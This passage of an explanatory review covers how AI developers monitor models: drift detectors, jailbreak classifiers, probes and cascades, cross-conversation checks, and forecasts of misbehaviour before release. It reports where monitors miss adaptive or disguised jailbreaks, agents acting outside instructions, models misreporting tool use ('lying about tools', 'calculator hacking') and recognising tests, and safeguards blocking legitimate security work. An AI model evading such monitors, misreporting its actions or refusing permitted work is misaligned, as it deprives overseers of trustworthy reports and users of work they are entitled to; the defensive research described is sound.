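Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three sets of tabular data, covering medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials, and on two collections of images. They created the shifts in the data themselves. In the medical data, they tilted the sample towards younger, better-educated patients after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model gives each prediction a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and the ranges still did so after the shift. On the average path over 200 runs, an ordinary conformal test martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not.

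To simulate concept drift, the team altered the true answers according to chosen inputs. They compared WATCH with an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that directly tracks how often the true value falls outside the predicted range. These are the average numbers of cases between the start of the drift and the alarm:

| Data | WATCH, strict guarantee | Direct tracking, strict | WATCH, weaker guarantee | Direct tracking, weaker |
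|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The strict versions had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the weaker ones averaged at least 20,000 cases between false alarms. Among the strict versions, WATCH was three to five times as fast. Among the weaker ones, it was only slightly faster on the medical data and no faster on the bicycle data, but its calculations took under a second, compared with 82 to 216 seconds for direct tracking.

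With reweighting, WATCH raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the ordinary martingale and took about as long to detect concept drift. When the team mixed mildly corrupted images with clean ones, WATCH averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms on handwritten digits, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary martingale. On small colour photographs, the figures were 12.2 and 34.3. WATCH missed slightly more alarms in these two tests (2.9 against 2.4, and 6.6 against 5.9), but fewer when the corruption was severe.

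Prinster and colleagues measure the delays by the number of labelled cases, so any time spent waiting for labels adds to them. Their experiments did not include a live deployment. They leave to future work both trials in real settings such as healthcare and versions for large general-purpose models and AI agents.

### What the guarantee assumes

The limit of 1/c depends on a condition that Prinster and colleagues left out of the first four versions of their paper and added in the fifth. Under this condition, which they call bag sufficiency, a new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Without it, each p-value can look perfectly even on its own and still give information about the others. In the team's example with three observations, the monitor's assumptions about the data are otherwise correct, but after the second p-value it can sometimes place a third bet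 with an expected gain of 8.3%. The stake then tends to grow by itself, and the limit on false alarms no longer holds. The team found the gap after asking Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to review the theory.

The correction does not affect the experiments, because WATCH assumes that cases are independent, which satisfies the condition. Independence is harder to count on in live data, and Pan and colleagues warn that dependence between successive observations undermines tests of this kind. Fraud, for example, often comes in waves, so one bad day makes another more likely.

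The software also departs from the theory in a second way. Once reweighting begins, WATCH stops adding to its reference data and compares every later case with the same fixed set. This makes the p-values depend on one another, so the proof strictly covers only the first reweighted case. It would cover later cases too if an operator drew fresh reference data for each one, or had so much that the set matched the true distribution of scores.

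The weights must also be accurate. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm over a change in the inputs because it used a simple classifier that could not tell old inputs from new ones. With a better classifier, it adapted to the same change without raising an alarm. An operator who sets the threshold at 100 should therefore treat the 1% as a target and check it against past data in which nothing went wrong.

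### Retraining misuse detectors

Attackers try to get around chatbots' safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its training would normally make it refuse. By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some attacks will succeed, watching for them, and quickly blocking all similar ones.

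Their best method starts with a few successful attacks that someone has noticed. For each attack strategy, a language model writes about 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. The developer uses these imitations, along with harmless requests, to retrain a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the chatbot. Finally, the developer adjusts the threshold so that the classifier refuses about as many requests as before.

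The team tested this with six attack strategies and three chatbots. After a single example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of altered variants that weren't in its training data by 93.6%. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. When the team trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, though the classifier had an advantage because its harmless training examples came from the same collection as the test requests.

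Peng and colleagues say rapid response works only if someone finds new attacks quickly, ideally before malicious users do, and the developer can update the system just as quickly. Each failure must also do little damage. Rapid response therefore suits misuse that takes many exchanges with a jailbroken model, but it is inadequate on its own if one answer could cause serious harm.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a misuse detector gets worse without updates. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated between February and December 2023. They sampled most of the jailbreaks from a public website, in proportion to each prompt's popularity or how fast that popularity was rising on a given day, so the data only approximate real traffic. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5%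 nine months later.

Retraining every week prevented most of this decline without further human labels. Each week the current detector classified the new prompts, and the team added them to the training data as if every classification were correct. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1%, this cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as when people labelled every prompt. It worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so last week's detector could still recognise nearly all of this week's attacks and learn their new features.

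Under less favourable conditions, self-training improved the detector much less and sometimes made it worse. With only one week of human-labelled data to start from and a false alarm rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while retraining every two months caught 95.5%, the same as never retraining. When the team retrained only the last layer of the model, which takes less compute, it caught 95.6% at a false alarm rate of 1%, while the same model without retraining caught 96.4%. Even the best version caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two kinds of machine-generated attack that did not appear in its data.

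Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, although evasion is what makes the case for adaptive misuse detection so strong. Their results show that a detector can keep up as jailbreaks change over time, but not how well it would do against someone who studies each weekly update. They further assume that the definition of a jailbreak stays the same. If the operator's policy changed, a detector trained on its own verdicts would keep applying the old policy until people supplied new labels.

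Later systems differ mainly in how they find new attacks to learn from. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learns from prompts unlike its earlier training data. Its developers updated a single filter on ten types of attack, one after another, and it blocked 100% of the test prompts for each type when training ran to completion. They tested each type right after its update, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter still blocked earlier types.

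*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) notes that harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic may never count as unfamiliar in that design, so the filter never learns from it. Other designs have different weaknesses. A filter that accumulates rules may have no rule that matches a new attack. A filter that stores past attacks must encounter each one before storing it, and generalises poorly to variants. If a second classifier picks the training examples, any attack it misses stays out of the training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* instead searches a service's live traffic for the filter's failures and has people confirm a small number of them before retraining.

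*GuardrailAgent* (2026) regularly searches outside the service for newly published jailbreak datasets and research papers, and adds examples and summaries of attack strategies to a knowledge store that the filter consults. In principle, a service can then prepare for an attack before anyone tries it there. But the system chooses datasets partly by their popularity, which is a rough guide to quality, and its searches cannot find unpublished attacks.

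## The case for checking in real time

Peng and colleagues concede that retraining a misuse detector after each new attack is not enough when a single answer could do serious harm. Developers that screen live traffic, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, design much of their monitoring for that case. Nobody can take back instructions for making a chemical weapon once a user has copied them, and if an AI agent wipes a database, the agent's owner may be unable to restore the data. Only a check that finishes before the user sees the answer or the agent acts can prevent such harm. A later check can at best limit the damage and stop the next attempt.

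### Blocking, parallel and batch checks

A blocking check holds back an answer or action until the check has finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one for higher-risk uses of Astra, a model released in September 2026. A classifier monitors the model's activations while the model generates an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check decides whether to block the answer. This sometimes delays answers to harmless requests too, and any text sent before the pause has already reached the user.

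A parallel check runs alongside the system and can interrupt it. OpenAI uses one to catch Astra acting outside its user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning, actions and conversation, and can pause or end the task if it finds a severe problem. The agent doesn't have to wait for the check, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. If an agent acts every two seconds and the check takes ten, the agent takes about five more actions before the check finishes. That may be acceptable while the agent is reading files but not while it is deleting them. An operator could therefore use a parallel check for most steps and a blocking check for irreversible ones. Signals such as a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports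 that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Spoken conversation leaves little time for either kind of check. For its voice models, OpenAI checks what the user and the model say in real time. The system can steer or interrupt a reply or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

Batch analysis examines stored records minutes or days later. AI News reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes, and that the company planned to move towards blocking it in real time. Thirty minutes is quick for an investigation, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. In slower cases, Anthropic (2026) describes criminals and spies misusing its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company disrupted each operation and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, but only after the misuse had begun.

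### Probes and cascades

Real-time checks have to cover every interaction, which can be expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that running a second language model of similar ability over each one could double the cost of a service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first filter of this kind, which used smaller models. It still added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

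A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it monitors, which the model has to compute anyway. The simplest type, a linear probe, gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The developer runs the model on texts labelled harmful or harmless, then adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model, with 4 billion parameters, would take about 8 billion operations per token, or about 20,000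 times as many.

Probes make more mistakes than the best language models in some tests, so developers combine the two in a cascade. The probe scores everything, and doubtful cases go to a slower, stronger model. If the first check costs c1 per case, the second costs c2, and a share r of cases goes on to the second, the average cost per case is

c1 + r × c2

With c1 = 1, c2 = 100 and r = 2%, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100, or 3, compared with 100 for running the strong model on every case. The 98% of cases that aren't passed to the strong model also avoid its longer wait. If r rises to 10%, the average becomes 11, of which the probe accounts for 1, so the share of cases passed on soon matters more than c1.

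The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because its alarms only trigger a second check. At r = 2%, the probe sends 20,000 of a million daily conversations to the stronger model. Nearly all of them will be harmless if real misuse is rare, and if the stronger model wrongly blocks 1% of them, about 200 people don't get an answer. Misses are harder to correct because the stronger model never checks conversations the probe doesn't flag. If the probe flags 98% of harmful conversations and the stronger model blocks 95% of those, the cascade stops about 93%. Designers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept a larger r.

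### Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, published their design in January 2026. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier filter had one classifier for prompts and another that assessed answers without their prompts. The new design replaces both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then reassesses the answer in light of it every few tokens. This change increased compute use by 50%.

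Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It used about a third as much compute and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. With c1 = 1, c2 = 3 and r = 10%, the formula gives an average of 1.3. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. In the final version, a linear probe replaces the smaller classifier and passes on 5.5% of traffic. Because c1 is then close to zero, the average falls to about 0.055 × 3, or 0.165. This is about an eighth of 1.3, which also agrees with the paper.

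Training the probe was difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to score each token as the model writes it. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score that passage as harmful too. The team therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score would not trigger an alarm. For cases that reach the second stage, the final score combines the probe's and the classifier's scores almost equally. This worked better than either alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

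The team paid outside testers to attack four versions of the filter. The team counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it drew answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Relative computing cost | High-risk failures | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
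| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final version that worked for all eight questions. The savings are clear, but the ranking by robustness is less certain because there were few failures. If the final version had been as weak as the first, the testers would have found an average of 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Testing also varied between versions because the team changed the questions and rewards. The paid testers found no attack on the two-classifier cascade that worked for all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

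The refusal rate for the final version comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background without blocking anyone. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have been harmful, so this is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals. The share of harmful requests that the system missed in the same traffic is unknown.

### Google DeepMind's probes

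Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in this domain, because a request to find a software flaw in order to fix it reads much like a request to exploit it. The probes monitor only what the user sends, including earlier turns of the conversation, and not the model's answer.

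A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so one harmful passage in a very long prompt barely changes the result. The team's preferred probe instead scores every run of ten tokens and uses the highest score. However, a longer text gives more chances for some run to score high by accident, and one variant that used maximum scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The preferred probe avoided this problem even though the team trained it only on short prompts. Training another probe on long prompts took 22 times the resources and gave only slightly better results overall.

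These are the error rates for the simple probe, the preferred probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to act as a classifier:

| Test | Simple probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarm rate** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security requests | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
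| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New disguised attacks written by an AI | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The team combined each classifier's error rates into one weighted average. A false alarm rate on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as a miss rate, because nearly all real traffic is harmless, and 25 times as much as a false alarm rate on security requests. The weighted error was 6.2% for the simple probe, 2.6% for the preferred one and 2.0% for Flash. The preferred probe came close to Flash's error at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

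Neither classifier would be safe to use alone for blocking. At a false alarm rate of 0.7%, the probe would stop 7,000 of every million ordinary coding requests. The team's cascade allows prompts that score below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash about 2% of prompts if every prompt costs the same to check. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

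The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the last row of the table shows how much a filter can miss when attacks differ from its training data.

### Patterns across conversations

A filter that judges each exchange separately would miss some misuse even if it judged every one perfectly. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might well ask either question, so there is little reason to block either one on its own.

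Requests from several conversations can together give much stronger evidence of an attack than any one of them alone. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is 20 times as likely as another user to make a certain kind of request. An account that makes such a request has about a 0.02% chance of belonging to an attacker. A second kind of request that is equally strong, independent evidence raises the chance to 0.4%, and a third raises it to about 7%. A monitor can combine this evidence only if it has access to the earlier conversations. A 7% chance is still too low to justify closing the account without further investigation.

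Developers who block in real time mostly accept this and add later analysis of whole accounts. Each method can make the other more useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, for accounts the company considers higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of requests and the monitors take in more context. Investigators' findings about an account can therefore change what the filter blocks later, but they come too late if the attacker already got everything they needed.

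### Blocking legitimate users

Blocking also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of an assistant, an operator who blocked every flagged conversation would wrongly interrupt about 105 conversations for each harm prevented. Most people would accept that to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent an insulting joke, so the case for blocking is much stronger for a short list of severe harms than for everything a policy forbids.

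The burden also falls mainly on certain professions. In DeepMind's tests, the preferred probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless security requests, nearly ten times its rate for ordinary coding. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their classifiers did. Within 48 hours of the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, security researchers complained that its safeguards blocked legitimate defensive work, according to the blog TokenKarma, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI admits that its checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work by long-running agents and tasks with no obvious link to security.

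OpenAI's main way of reducing the amount of legitimate work its safeguards block is to give selected users wider access. Defenders sometimes write a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for authorised defensive work. The gap gives an idea of how much useful work the standard safeguards prevent, and they still prevent it for people outside the programme. OpenAI also tries to make wrongful interruptions less disruptive. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in software connected directly to the model, the task stops.

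### What the operator has to keep

A check on a single exchange can discard the text as soon as it finishes, without keeping a record. Most of the privacy problem comes from analyzing multiple conversations together to catch what those checks miss. Many business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that its existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

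In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models. The company expected the rule to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", in a risk report that Axios quotes. Anthropic said that by default none of its staff could read the stored conversations. This did not satisfy customers with strict confidentiality duties, and the company dropped the requirement within three months, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. Under the replacement, activity data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, according to TechRadar.

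OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The customer keeps the content on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem it finds. OpenAI's staff cannot read the content even after an alert, so they have to rely on the software's assessment unless the customer chooses to share the conversation. The announcement doesn't include detection or false alarm rates, which matter more than usual when staff cannot check the content themselves.

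## The case for predicting failures before they happen

A monitor that responds instantly to a failure can still be too late to prevent harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with a rule against collisions. Enforcing the rule achieves little once a crash is unavoidable, but a monitor that detects the car speeding up towards a busy junction still has time to brake. Supporters of predictive monitoring want to give operators that extra time, whether a few seconds during a task or a few weeks before a new model's release. But operators then have to act on failures that might never have happened, so they need to know how reliable the predictions are.

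### Predicting an answer from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether this reasoning can be used to predict whether a model will comply with a harmful request. The researchers gave open models harmful requests, such as asking how to smuggle drugs across a border. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from that point. An automated evaluator labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the model's activations at the end of the last sentence.

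The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to whether its answer would be safe. In one case the model reasoned that smuggling is illegal and that it shouldn't give actual methods, then gave them anyway. The team compared the probe with seven computer science graduate students and with language models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 60 test cases. They used the F1 score, which here combines the share of safe answers a monitor recognised with the share of its "safe" verdicts that were right, on a scale from 0 to 100. Trained on 100 examples, the probe scored 62, while no person or language model scored above 57. Students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

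A lead of five points on 60 cases could easily be chance. On three larger test sets, the probe scored 69 to 74, beating the best text-based monitor by 9 to 19 points. But those results are for one model. On another model, built from Llama, the lead shrank to about six points, and one text classifier beat the probe 61 to 54 on a measure that covers every possible alarm threshold.

The probe's score rose steadily from about 50, when it had seen none of the reasoning, to between 75 and 80, when it had seen all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that it needs about half the reasoning to be reliable. If a chatbot shows users its answer only after the reasoning ends, a check at that point is still in time and more accurate, so stopping the reasoning early mainly saves computation. The study covered only refusals of harmful requests, by models whose developers had added no safety training after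 teaching them to reason. Up to three quarters of the answers in the data were unsafe, so the scores don't show how many false alarms the probe would raise in ordinary traffic.

### Estimating where an agent is heading

Early prediction matters more for agents, because their actions take effect before the task is finished. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a household robot puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a parcel. It must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that only checks for violations would not report a problem until the robot had been away too long.

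The ProbGuard system (originally Pro2Guard) learns from recordings of earlier runs. Experts choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, and each possible combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often each state led to another and converts the counts into probabilities. It can add one to the count of every transition the experts consider possible, so that a rare transition missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

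Here is an invented example with three states: the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, it is away with the stove on, or it has been away too long, which is the unsafe state. In the recordings, a robot in the kitchen stayed there at the next step 90% of the time and left 10% of the time. A robot that was away came back 60% of the time, stayed away 30% of the time, and reached the unsafe state 10% of the time. Let a(n) be the chance of reaching the unsafe state within n steps from the kitchen, and b(n) the same chance from the "away" state. Both are zero when n = 0, and after that

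a(n) = 0.9 × a(n−1) + 0.1 × b(n−1)

b(n) = 0.6 × a(n−1) + 0.3 × b(n−1) + 0.1

| Steps ahead | Risk from the kitchen | Risk from "away" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 16.8% |

Suppose the operator requires at least a 90% chance of staying safe over the next five steps. In the kitchen the chance is 95.3%, so the monitor raises no alarm. When the robot leaves, the chance drops to 83.2% and the monitor intervenes while the robot can still turn back or switch off the stove.

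Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, on seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. They also ran it on drives that ended safely, to count false alarms:

| Required chance of staying safe | Warning before the violation | Safe drives with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds | 100% |

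The 38.7-second warning comes from a setting at which the monitor also flagged every safe drive, so its alarms could not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At the setting with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. REDriver, an older monitor, at its strictest setting warned earlier than ProbGuard did at its no-false-alarm setting in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. Wang and colleagues give no false alarm rate for REDriver, so it is unclear which monitor predicts better.

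They also tested a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. With no monitor, 41% of its runs were unsafe and it completed 59% of its tasks. Halting the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold worked better overall, with 14% of runs unsafe and 48% of tasks completed. The warning has to come early because the agent needs time to change its plan.

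The main weakness is the assumption that only the present state matters. In the three-state example, a robot that left a moment ago and one that left nine minutes ago are both "away", so the monitor assigns them the same risk. Designers can split the state by time elapsed, but each new state needs more data. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario. By their analysis, they would need between 185 and about 1,000 runs to keep the driving estimates within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, even if the chosen states left out nothing relevant.

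### What a clean test leaves open

The methods described so far predict the outcome of a single case. An operator may also want to know how many failures to expect across millions of uses, and a test with no failures is weaker evidence about that than it might seem.

If a developer tests n independent requests and none fails, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests, and this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

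### Extrapolating from near misses

The 3/n rule treats all clean results alike, although some requests come much closer to causing a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to make forecasts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each request in a small sample. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values to estimate the probability for the most dangerous request in a much larger set.

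The extrapolation uses the fact that, if p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous request among n, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n once n is large. Extreme value theory predicts this pattern for many distributions. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies log p by about the same fraction.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the most dangerous of 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ for the most dangerous of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 requests and 1.8 at 100,000. The forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 requests is then 10⁻¹·⁸, or a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

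The same line also forecasts the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even when every request is nearly safe. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 probability of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

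Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by many orders of magnitude, mostly among very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests in the sample.

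To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for any useful instructions. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

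The team suggests using the method on live traffic too. An operator could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. They have not tested this, and in their experiments the larger set was at most about a thousand times the size of the sample.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's misbehaviour by having it continue past conversations. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a language model checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies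 with each kind is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

A test built from real conversations is also harder for a model to recognise. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled nearly all the traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

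Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
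| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lies about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its worst miss, in the last row, was calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

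OpenAI's usual tests reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in seven. The simulation had less of an advantage over simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Its estimates were closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average by the score the team had chosen in advance. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be, so a developer can't rely on the simulation only for them.

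Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and observed rates. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changes.

### When future use differs from the sample

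The main objection to all these methods is that they assume future use will resemble the sample. People ask a more capable model for different things, and attackers study the model they want to break. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only changes in the number of requests, not changes in the kind of request.

Williams and colleagues measured how much such changes mattered. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that the users' messages came from the right period and only the test setup differed from real use. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between its test software and the software that serves users, and it has since fixed that difference.

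OpenAI also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, because outside evaluators generally can't get access to recent private conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent data to 2.44 with WildChat. For ordinary chat, two-year-old conversations therefore still give a rough forecast. Newer ones are better, partly because misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models.

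This evidence does not test the strongest form of the objection, because the GPT-5 models were similar and the team replayed only one reply at a time. An agent that works for hours may fail through a sequence of steps that each look harmless. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and concluded that evaluations should match the mix and length of real tasks.

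Agents are also hard to simulate, because an unreleased model could do real damage on live systems. For coding agents, OpenAI had another language model imitate the agent's tool responses. The simulation became much more realistic when that model could consult the original run, the code at the time, past tool responses and read-only network connections. A separate model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

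OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Reviewers may also overlook a problem that appears only once or twice, so Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only after ten cases. With about 700,000 replies, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only kinds that occur in more than 0.003% of replies. The 3/n rule would give a limit about one seventh as high. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) accordingly lists deployment simulation as one method among several, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

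### How to score a forecast

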